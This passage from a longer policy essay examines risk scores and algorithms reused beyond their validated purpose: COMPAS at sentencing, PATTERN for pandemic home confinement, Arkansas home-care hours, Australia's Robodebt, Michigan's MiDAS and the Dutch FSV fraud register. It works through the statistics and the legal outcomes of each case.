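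The first of these reasons is weak, because confirming that the answers are right does not show whether the formula weighs them sensibly. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test courts apply to expert evidence at trial. The justices did not consider this, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. As a result, no one was responsible for checking whether the method suited the question.

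The justices did restrict the new use. A judge may consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk people from prison, when judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should carry five warnings:

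- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can pick out a group at high risk but not a particular dangerous person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is national, nobody has finished a validation for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.
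- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are honest, and the court wanted officials to update them as evidence arrived. But they do not replace the missing study, and the judge, who usually has no training in statistics, must still work out how much to discount the score.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is also hard to follow in practice. For a defendant on the border between probation and prison, deciding whether he "can be supervised safely" is nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison him. The court answered that a score must never decide the question. Judge Horne had said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this, though any judge could make that claim afterward and nobody could check it.

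Northpointe, now called equivant, welcomed the decision. Its notice, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, said the state could keep using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions" and quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limits. In its manual, the company had never drawn as firm a line as Brennan did in court, since it invites agencies there to configure the tool for "various decision points". A few months after the ruling, Michigan issued a handbook, the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), for including COMPAS in presentence reports.

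### Whether a forecast can justify a punishment

Collins compares sentencing by score to off-label prescribing, in which a doctor gives a patient an approved drug for a condition that regulators never approved it for. She argues that corrections staff decide how to carry out a punishment that a judge has already set, so it makes sense for them to ask who is likely to be arrested again and what might prevent it. A sentencing judge, by contrast, decides how much punishment a person is due, which depends heavily on what the person did and how much he is to blame.

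The tools contain little about either. Most of them leave out the current offense, because its seriousness does not help predict reoffending. Many count any new arrest as a failure, even for something minor that never led to a charge. They also draw on facts such as sex, schooling and employment, for which nobody deserves prison. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains colleagues to use these scores, told ProPublica that a man who molested a child every day for a year might score as low risk because he has a job, while a homeless drunk might score as high risk. Boessenecker uses the scores to decide on conditions of probation.

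Collins concludes that courts may imprison people because of characteristics they are not to blame for, even though they pose no danger to the public, and that scores meant to reduce imprisonment could increase it.

Collins's comparison with off-label drug use understates her case in one way. A clinical trial can settle whether a drug works for a second condition, but even a study showing that COMPAS ranks convicted defendants perfectly would not answer her main objection, because no fact about the future can establish what someone deserves for a past act. Collins applies the off-label description to every use of risk assessment at sentencing. Chanenson and Hyatt (2016), in *The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, apply it only to some jurisdictions and exclude those that have systematically built risk information into their sentencing.

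Supporters reply that judges have always guessed who is dangerous, and that a tested formula is more accurate than intuition. The Wisconsin justices made a similar point, noting that many decisions in criminal justice rest on a judge's hunch or an officer's habit. In a 2010 case about the LSI-R, Indiana's supreme court also encouraged judges to use such tools. It allowed the scores to shape how a person serves a sentence but not to determine its length. *Connecting the Dots*, a white paper that uses COMPAS as its example, presents risk-informed sentencing as more objective and as a remedy for America's high rate of imprisonment.

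Some evidence supports the last point. Virginia has used a risk tool since 2002 to find nonviolent offenders who could safely stay out of prison, and in 2014 its judges gave alternative sentences to nearly half of the defendants assessed. Growth in the state's prison population also slowed sharply, although many other factors affect that.

The two sides disagree less about accuracy than about whether expected future crimes may lengthen a sentence. People who accept longer sentences for this reason can treat Collins's objection as a demand for better tools. The American Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model statutes, took this position in 2017 when it approved a sentencing code that lets high scores support harsher punishment and low scores support leniency. Virginia has allowed longer sentences for high-scoring sex offenders since 2001. People who think punishment should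 never exceed what the crime deserves can still accept a score that only shortens sentences, because it does not make low-risk defendants worse off.

The second position is easier to defend for tools like COMPAS. To lengthen a sentence fairly, a court would need evidence that the extra prison time prevents crime. A forecast of reoffending does not provide that evidence, because it does not compare how a person would behave after a short sentence and after a long one. Diversion requires less evidence, because the court only needs to be confident that most of the people it sends home will not reoffend.

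### What judges did with the scores

Most jurisdictions give judges the scores without saying what the scores are for. Collins expects each score to act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments toward it even when people distrust it. The legal scholar Sonja Starr gave 83 criminal law students a hypothetical case and found that a risk prediction affected the sentences they chose. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found a similar influence on judges, probation officers and lawyers, though neither study involved real defendants.

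*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis that uses Wisconsin corrections data, finds that COMPAS predicts reoffending reasonably well in general, but that a person's risk level may not correspond to the length of their sentence. Judges seem to depart from the scores often. They may be following the limits in *Loomis*, or each may be using the scores in their own way. The thesis calls for standard training and for judges to explain their reasoning.

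The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, a useful comparison because the state designed its tool for sentencing, in their 2024 article *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges responded to the tool by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges relied on the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Youth makes a person more likely to reoffend and, in most judges' eyes, less to blame. The conflict that Collins describes therefore arose even with a tool designed for sentencing.

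Agencies have since received better advice about disclosure. The CSG Justice Center's national guidelines, *Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (2022), recommend that agencies tell everyone who works with a post-conviction tool what its developers intended it for and how they validated it, and that they write a policy for its local use. Agencies are still extending COMPAS to new uses. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, for example, uses it to predict misconduct in custody. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* explains that researchers tested it against that outcome in 2020 and again after the jail's population had changed. Courts cannot test its use in sentencing as easily, because they have no agreed outcome to test a sentence against.

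### A release cutoff in a pandemic

The Justice Department created PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Need) under the First Step Act, a 2018 prison reform law. It predicts whether someone will return to federal custody or be arrested again within three years of release, not counting traffic offenses other than drunk or drugged driving. The Bureau of Prisons uses it to help decide who can earn early release, and prisoners can lower their scores by completing programs. By January 15, 2020, the bureau had given every prisoner a first score.

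Ten weeks later, COVID-19 was spreading through crowded prisons, and Congress was about to let the bureau move prisoners to home confinement earlier and for longer. On March 26 Attorney General William Barr sent the bureau a memo on whom to move first, *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*. The factors included the prisoner's age, medical vulnerability, conduct and PATTERN score, and the security level of the prison. A prisoner whose score was "anything above a minimum" would not get priority, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site.

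Reusing the score was attractive because staff had to sort a very large number of people quickly and already had a score on file for each. The risk of new crime is also reasonable to consider before sending prisoners home. But the bureau was using the score for a different decision with a different consequence, and the forecast covered the wrong period. PATTERN's forecast covers the three years after a person leaves custody. The bureau needed to know what someone would do at home in the coming months, while still serving a sentence and able to be sent back to prison.

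The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), which about 150 organizations signed on April 3, objected that PATTERN was not intended for deciding which prisoners could leave to avoid the virus. It pointed out that PATTERN does not measure medical risk and that the outcome it predicts includes technical violations, such as breaking a condition of supervision. In a Justice Department sample, only 7% of Black men had a minimum-risk score, compared with 30% of white men. Prisoners had also had less than three months to improve their first scores.

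Their most specific objection was to the cutoff for the minimum-risk group. Nobody had set PATTERN's categories with a pandemic in mind, and a prisoner with an 89% chance of staying out of trouble for three years would still fall outside that group.

Under the threshold formula, refusing priority makes sense only if a person's risk *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*). *H* is the harm of keeping a person in prison who would have stayed out of trouble, and *M* is the harm of sending home a person who then gets into trouble. Refusing priority at a risk of 11% therefore makes sense only if *M* is at least eight times *H*. If that ratio was right before the pandemic and the danger of infection tripled *H*, the cutoff should rise to 3 / (3 + 8), or about 27%.

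How much *H* rose was disputed. Barr's memo said that many prisoners would be safer in federal prisons, where the population is controlled and medical care is available. If he was right, the old cutoff needed little adjustment. The first federal prisoner to die of COVID-19 died two days after the memo. House Judiciary Committee Democrats told Barr that his claim about safety troubled them.

In April 2021 the bureau extended eligibility to people with low scores as well as those with minimum scores, while tightening other conditions. By May 2023 it had moved 13,204 people home under the CARES Act. Of these, 22 (0.17%) had been arrested for a new offense, according to *CARES Act Home Confinement*, from the Office of Senator Cory Booker. The bureau had returned 521 people to prison in all. *Safer, Smarter, and Cheaper*, a case for home confinement by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, attributes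 296 of those returns to drug or alcohol use, 90 to people not being where they were supposed to be, 113 to technical violations and 22 to new offenses.

The Niskanen Center compares the 0.17% with a study's finding that 33.7% of released federal prisoners were rearrested within three years. The comparison is unfair because the bureau selected people who seemed safe, many of them were old or ill, and few had been in home confinement for three years.

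The Federal Bureau of Prisons tried to correct for this in its own study, the *Brief Technical Evaluation Report* (2024). The researcher, Jason Gwinn, matched people who went home under the CARES Act with similar prisoners who did not, and counted a new arrest or a return to federal prison as a failure.

| Share who failed | CARES Act home confinement | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| During home confinement, everyone | 4.6% | 6.9% |
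| During home confinement, matched pairs | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| In the year after release, everyone | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| In the year after release, matched pairs | 3.7% | 5.0% |

Matching reverses the first result and shrinks the second. The higher failure rate during home confinement is probably largely because people who went home under the CARES Act could spend longer there and so had more time to fail. When Gwinn adjusted for time, the difference was small enough to be chance. The advantage after release disappeared when he compared the CARES Act group only with others who had been in home confinement. The bureau nevertheless announced the study under the title *CARES Act Shows Promise in Reducing Recidivism* (2024). A more cautious reading is that sending these people home early did no visible harm to public safety.

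This makes it likely, but does not prove, that the original cutoff was too strict. The bureau has no home-confinement outcomes for the people it kept in prison because of their scores. Results for the low-risk prisoners who became eligible in 2021 could have filled part of the gap, but the study does not report them separately.

The best test would have compared people just above a cutoff with people just below it, since the two groups would be nearly alike. Gwinn considered this but could not do it because the bureau had recorded only each person's risk category, not the underlying score. Staff had calculated the early scores by hand, with errors, so he could not reconstruct them accurately. The Justice Department reviews PATTERN every year, but those reviews test how well it predicts reoffending after release. Keeping the raw scores would have taken almost no effort and would have let the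 bureau check the decision it was making with them.

A 2023 Justice Department rule, *Home Confinement Under the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act*, let the bureau leave people at home after the emergency ended. The results have since become an argument for wider use. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) presented vetting with PATTERN as a model for releasing prisoners.

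### From nursing-home budgets to hours of home care

Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, began as a way to pay nursing homes. Residents differ greatly in how much staff time they take, and a home that receives the same fee for everyone has a reason to turn the sickest away. In a 1994 article, *Refining a case-mix measure for nursing homes*, Brant Fries and colleagues measured the staff time spent on 7,658 residents in seven states. Their formula sorts residents into 44 groups by medical condition and by how much help they need with tasks such as eating and moving. The groups accounted for about 55% of the variation in the daily cost of care.

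Researchers later adapted the groups for people living at home, so there was some evidence beyond nursing homes. In a 2008 paper, Jeff Poss and colleagues tested the groups on nearly 30,000 periods of home care in Ontario, Canada. The groups accounted for about 37% of the variation in cost when cost included unpaid help from relatives, and about a fifth when it included only paid care.

Arkansas pays for home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Nurses used to assess each person and recommend a number of hours. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using software to set the hours. A nurse still asked the questions, but the software sorted each person into a group based on the answers, and the group determined how many hours of care the person got.

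The tool's scope had changed in four ways. Arkansas was applying groups that began in nursing homes to people living in their own homes, and using them to set one person's care instead of an institution's income. Officials treated the average care that similar people had used as a measure of what each person needed. A low figure could now leave someone with nobody to help them wash, eat or use the toilet.

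A formula that works well for a nursing home can fail a person at home even if its averages are exactly right. Suppose the people in a group need an average of 30 hours of care a week, and three of them need 20, 30 and 40 hours. A nursing home with all three receives enough for 90 hours, and its staff can spend less time with the first resident and more with the third. If the three live alone and each gets 30 hours, the first has 10 too many and the third has 10 too few, and the extra hours cannot be moved from one home to the other.

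The department's argument for the change was that two nurses might recommend different hours for the same person, whereas a formula gives equal hours for equal answers. That consistency helps only if the hours are about right. Hospital and prison agencies have at least published tests of their tools against outcomes. Arkansas could have run the software alongside the nurses for a few months, without acting on its results, and investigated every case in which the two differed widely.

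People who depended on the program found the differences themselves. The plaintiffs who sued in state court, all with profound physical disabilities, said the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Losses this large show that the formula and the nurses were measuring different things, but not that every cut was wrong, since some people may have had more hours than they needed.

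The software also contained errors. Lecher reported that the state's contractor had used a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse who saw a person's disability would notice if the diagnosis were missing from the calculation, but nurses had no power to correct the hours under the new system, so these mistakes led to cuts in care.

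Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, challenged their reductions in federal court in 2016, and Marshall, the district judge, issued an order that year. Ledgerwood and others then sued in state court, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The trial judge temporarily stopped the department from using it, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the system until the department adopted it by the proper procedure.

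The judges therefore decided the state case on how Arkansas had made the rule and did not have to determine whether the groups measured need. The department could fix a faulty notice without collecting evidence about hours. In 2019 it brought in a different system that also relied on algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first system, reports that the new one classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their help immediately, before they could appeal.

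## A signal to investigate becomes the decision

After Arkansas switched to software, nurses still asked the questions but could no longer correct the hours. Australia's welfare agency made a similar change to a long-running check. It still compared tax records with the earnings that people on benefits had declared, but it dropped most of the investigation that used to follow a mismatch. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could demand documents.

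### What a mismatch used to lead to

Australians on income support declared their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, then a program of the Department of Human Services. The law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income, so that people got help when they had little money. Employers reported pay to the tax office, normally as one total for the year.

The department had matched the two sets of records since 2004, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The matching identified about 300,000 likely overpayments a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest.

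An officer first checked the file and could often see an innocent explanation, such as a person who had declared wages from "Maccas" when the tax record named McDonald's. If the mismatch remained, the officer sent a legal notice asking for payslips. If none came, the officer used the department's powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could average the annual figure only after these steps had failed. The department's guidelines warned that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong answer for someone who had worked only part of the year.

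Between 2007 and 2010, 17% to 25% of the mismatches that staff raised with people did not lead to a debt. That is a respectable result for a tool used to select files for review, but it shows that a mismatch alone did not prove an overpayment.

### How the online system made a debt

In early 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years. It tried the new approach in pilots and then in 100,000 cases that staff handled by hand. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week through an online system, which worked as follows:

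1. The software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had declared.
2. It sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address, giving them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income.
3. If the person did not go online within 14 days, it sent a reminder.
4. If the person still did not respond, accepted the annual figure, or filled in only some of the fortnights, the software spread the remaining income evenly over the period the employer had reported.
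5. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, charged the person for any apparent overpayment and, in many cases, added a 10% "recovery fee".

The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares zero income for each fortnight on benefits. Her employer reports that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period, since the tax office does not require exact dates. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

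Under simplified rules for illustration, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 is entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. She received A$500, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. With the fee, she is billed A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

The annual total and everything she declared are correct. The error comes from using a yearly figure to work out fortnightly income. If the employer had given the exact dates, the software would have assigned her A$2,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing afterward, and there would have been no debt.

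Averaging can also hide a real debt. If a man on benefits all year earns A$1,000 in each of two fortnights and declares neither, the department has overpaid him by A$900. Averaged over the year, his A$2,000 comes to A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$100 limit, so the software finds no debt.

Glenn investigated several complaints in which staff had recalculated a debt using better evidence of earnings.

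| Complainant | What had happened | First debt | After recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | Left a job in November, but the employer's record covered the whole year | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Mr S | Worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he claimed only when out of work | A$3,777 | A$0 |
| Ms C | Studied while working for several casual employers | A$4,386 | A$508 |
| Ms G | Received notices in an online account she had set up only for health insurance | A$2,914 | A$610 |
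| Ms D | Had payslips but could not find where to enter fortnightly pay | A$2,203 | A$332 |
| Ms B | The letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas | A$1,442 | A$268 |

These six debts together fell from about A$20,600 to about A$1,700. They are not a reliable guide to the scheme's error rate, because people with wrong debts were more likely to complain.

### Whether people could correct the result

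The department made the change because checking by hand was expensive, which left about 280,000 likely overpayments of public money unexamined each year. It told the Ombudsman that it had used averaging since the early 1980s and had always asked people for evidence of their earnings. It would also reassess a debt whenever someone brought new information. In its pilot, about 2% of people appealed, fewer than usual.

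Glenn accepted much of this argument. He found that the matching process had not changed, that it was reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy, and that the system could calculate a debt accurately if a person entered the right income. About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, about the same share as before, and he objected to critics who called this an error rate.

He was right that a letter asking for an explanation is not an accusation, and that a person who clears up the mismatch has not received a wrong debt. But the comparison with the earlier 20% is weak. In the old process, an officer could write to the employer and clear someone who never replied. The new system could clear only people who explained the mismatch themselves, so a similar percentage of cleared cases does not show that the remaining debts were equally accurate.

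The effect of this shift in the burden of proof is easy to calculate. Suppose the department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe nothing. If 40% of them reply and correct the record, 80 clear themselves and the other 120 get a bill. The 800 who do owe something get one too, so 120 of 920 bills, or 13%, go to people with no debt at all. In general, if *q* is the share of people who owe nothing and *r* is the share of them who successfully correct the record, the share of wrong bills is

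*q* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q* × *r*)

This somewhat pessimistically assumes that averaging produces a debt for everyone who owes nothing and doesn't correct the record. It also leaves out people such as Ms D, who owed something but far less than she was billed.

| Share of innocent people who correct the record | Wrong bills if 20% owe nothing | Wrong bills if 50% owe nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
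| 40% | 13% | 38% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |

Both inputs were probably getting worse. Only 40% of people in the department's 2015 pilot made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure. Some may have owed the money, but others, like Mr S, confirmed a correct annual total without knowing that the software would average it. The share who owed nothing was also likely to rise, a risk Glenn himself noted, because staff had always taken the riskiest files first and the online system worked through the rest.

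Failing to reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who owe nothing. Many of those who didn't reply had stopped receiving Centrelink payments years earlier and moved house. Others could not use the online system or had worked for a business that no longer existed. Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. None of these reasons for not replying has much to do with owing money. Election officials have the same difficulty interpreting unanswered notices to voters.

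The department had the power to get payroll records from employers, but to save money, it had stopped using that power. It nevertheless maintained that it decided on the best information available. The inquiry found that officials had also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

The department had never modeled how many debts averaging would overstate, so Glenn suggested that it test a large sample, including the debts of people who had not replied. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

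In February 2017, the department began sending letters by registered mail, accepting bank statements, allowing more time, and trying to phone people who had not responded. These changes would help more people correct their records, but the software still averaged the income of those who did not. That July, the Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledged in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) that the calculation was the same as before but the information going into it was different.

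### Warnings about the law

Officials knew before the scheme began that it might be unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with a law based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

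Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the four other people the inquiry had referred to it, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

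Officials deceived the Ombudsman, which limits how far his report can be relied on. They first gave his office a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the department had since changed the process to address it. His report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound. His evidence about letters, phone calls and individual debts is still useful because it comes from complaints and from the system itself.

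Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set debts aside because averaging could not prove income. The department corrected those cases without appealing but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft that was never finalized, that averaging was not permitted.

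Two people then took cases to the Federal Court. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded in an opinion in September 2019 that an averaged figure could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration that reached the same conclusion.

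The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for legislation to the Cabinet proposal. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly permits it.

### The cost of the scheme

A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, but the commission's figures for refunds and canceled debts add up to roughly A$2.5 billion. Both totals leave out the harm to people who spent months disputing a debt or went without food to pay it. News outlets reported the suicide of a young man as early as the summer of 2016–17.

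The first class action settlement, in 2020, covered only interest on money that people had wrongly paid, and about half of them would have received less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Lawyers appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, or up to A$548.5 million with costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on June 23, 2026. By then, about 125,000 people had registered and the total cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

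Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026, while people who chose an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that ministers planned legislation to stop the compensation from counting as income and reducing people's benefits.

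### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Its software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), cost US$47 million and went into use in 2013. Until August 2015, it could both find signs of fraud for staff to examine and decide by itself that someone had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

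The state first reviewed 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

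In 72% of those later reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. If someone earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and was then laid off, averaging would show US$500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which the person claimed benefits. The agency treated these averaged wages as proof of undeclared work until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice.

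Cases that staff had handled were reversed less often, which suggests that human involvement helped, though those cases may have differed in other ways. It did not help enough, because staff who rely on an averaged wage will reach the same wrong conclusion as the software. Fraud models that keep a caseworker's review depend on the caseworker having better evidence than the model does.

A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. The agency reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some of these people may have been working. The agency found that there had been no overpayment in only 5% of the reversals. But a fraud finding requires proof, which the agency did not have.

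Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a data import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Of the fraud findings that people did appeal, only 8% were upheld.

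In early 2017, the agency settled a lawsuit over the computer's decisions and said it would keep delaying collection during appeals, according to its notice *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). That August, it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that refunds exceeded US$20.8 million. The state later awarded Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported.

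Even during its review, the agency often struggled to get weekly wage records from employers. Unemployed workers asking former employers for the same records would have had less leverage, and many would have faced a deadline.

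## A list of suspects is passed to other agencies

In Australia and Michigan, the agencies that found the mismatches also treated them as proof. An office that receives a flag from another office is more likely to make this mistake because it knows less about the case. It often sees only a name and a flag, while the office that sent it may know that the flag came from an anonymous letter, that investigations of such letters usually find nothing, or that a colleague cleared the person last spring.

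### What the Dutch fraud register held

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid benefits for rent, health insurance and childcare, kept a register called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signaling facility) from November 2013 to February 2020. Staff used it to record "signals" of possible or proven fraud. They had a good reason to share these, because the authority had 13 largely independent regional directorates. With FSV, an official in Rotterdam could see that colleagues in Groningen had already dealt with the same person.

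Investigators at the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained a copy of the database and counted 542,284 signals about at least 244,273 people, according to its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). Some signals dated from 2000, because staff had copied in an older register and almost never deleted anything.

| Type of entry | Number | What it meant |
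|---|---|---|
| Tax returns and benefit claims | 386,475 | Often, that automatic selection rules had picked the return or claim for checking |
| Projects and other | 63,340 | Various, including many police reports |
| Tips | 46,734 | A neighbor, a company or another public body had reported the person |
| Requests for information | 45,735 | Another public body had asked about the person |

The register also held about 1,500 victims of fraud, and nearly 1,800 people who were minors when staff entered them.

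These entries varied widely in reliability. When staff loaded selected tax returns in bulk, they ticked the "fraud" box for all of them because about 80% of such returns ended in a correction. Many of these people had only been unable to prove an expense. One employee explained that the team had assumed nobody would act on the tick. An employee who handled tips said that nine times out of ten the staff did not believe a report that a neighbor had a big car, but they registered it anyway. When the two tax directorates investigated a signal and found no fraud, they generally did not record that in FSV.

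More than 5,000 employees had access to the register by 2019. Counter staff, who had the fewest access rights, could see only whether a person was in it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found nothing in the manual to suggest that this search excluded entries that were just requests for information. A "yes" could therefore mean no more than that a municipality had once checked the income of someone on welfare.

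The software also displayed how many times a person appeared. According to an internal assessment, one tip was meant to count for nothing, while two could justify an investigation. This works if the tips are independent. Suppose 5% of the people in a group have committed fraud, and they are four times as likely to be the subject of a tip as the others. One tip raises the chance that a person has committed fraud from 5% to 17%, and a second, independent tip raises it to 46%. If the second entry is the same tip forwarded by another office, the chance stays at 17%, but the software still shows a 2. This was a real possibility, since "duplicate" was among the most common reasons staff gave when they did remove an entry.

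### How a mark in the register blocked debt relief

The most damaging part of an entry was a box labeled "1x1". Ticking it sent a person's debts to a special team in the collection department because of possible fraud. Some collection staff took a tick as proof of fraud, and they decided who could have a debt written off or join a settlement, in which a debtor pays what they can afford for a time and creditors waive the rest.

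The consultancy PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) covered 114,978 people whom the directorate for private individuals had registered from 2014 to 2019, and found that 40% had the 1x1 mark. From a sample of 480 entries, PwC estimated that about 5,000 people had asked for a write-off or a settlement after the investigation recorded in FSV. The department had refused about 3,900 people who had the mark, although nobody had found intent or gross negligence. PwC acknowledged that there could be other reasons for the refusals but thought the number too large to be chance. This gives reason to suspect that the mark led to refusals, but measuring its effect would require the refusal rate for similar debtors who had no mark.

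The tax authority later reviewed the cases. A letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), the junior finance minister, attributes 3,837 refused payment plans or write-offs to FSV and 32,819 to other causes. It also attributes a provisional 300 refused settlements to FSV and 3,570 to other causes. On these figures, FSV accounts for about one refusal in ten, a much smaller share than PwC's estimate suggests, though the authority was judging its own conduct. People refused a personal payment plan had to repay a benefits debt within 24 months, whatever their income, so a debt of €12,000 meant €500 a month.

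The benefits office used FSV differently. It registered only the signals it thought worth investigating, and it did record the results. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a draft with provisional figures, covers 9,084 people whom this office registered. Almost half were on a watch list, for an average of 4.8 years, and officials manually checked every new claim or change these people made. Investigators had cleared about 1,200 people on the list, but about 400 of them stayed on it. The office also put about 900 people on the list after they did things like ask a question, report identity theft or request a payment plan.

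Other offices also used the register. Three models that looked for risky sales tax returns counted a person's presence in FSV as a warning sign, and criminal investigators could consult the register. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), summarizing PwC's findings, told parliament that the largest effects occurred when a signal left the directorate that had entered it. Staff in another department of the same agency can know as little about a flag's origins as staff at a separate agency.

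Investigators found no decision approving these wider uses. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens searched the minutes of the bodies that might have discussed FSV before its launch. The fraud management team had never discussed it, and the small-business directorate, which owned the register, had mentioned it once, as a place to record incoming signals. By the end of 2018, draft work instructions in the benefits office referred to FSV for decisions on fines. The practice was becoming procedure, although no one had examined whether a signal was good enough evidence for such decisions.

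### What left the tax authority

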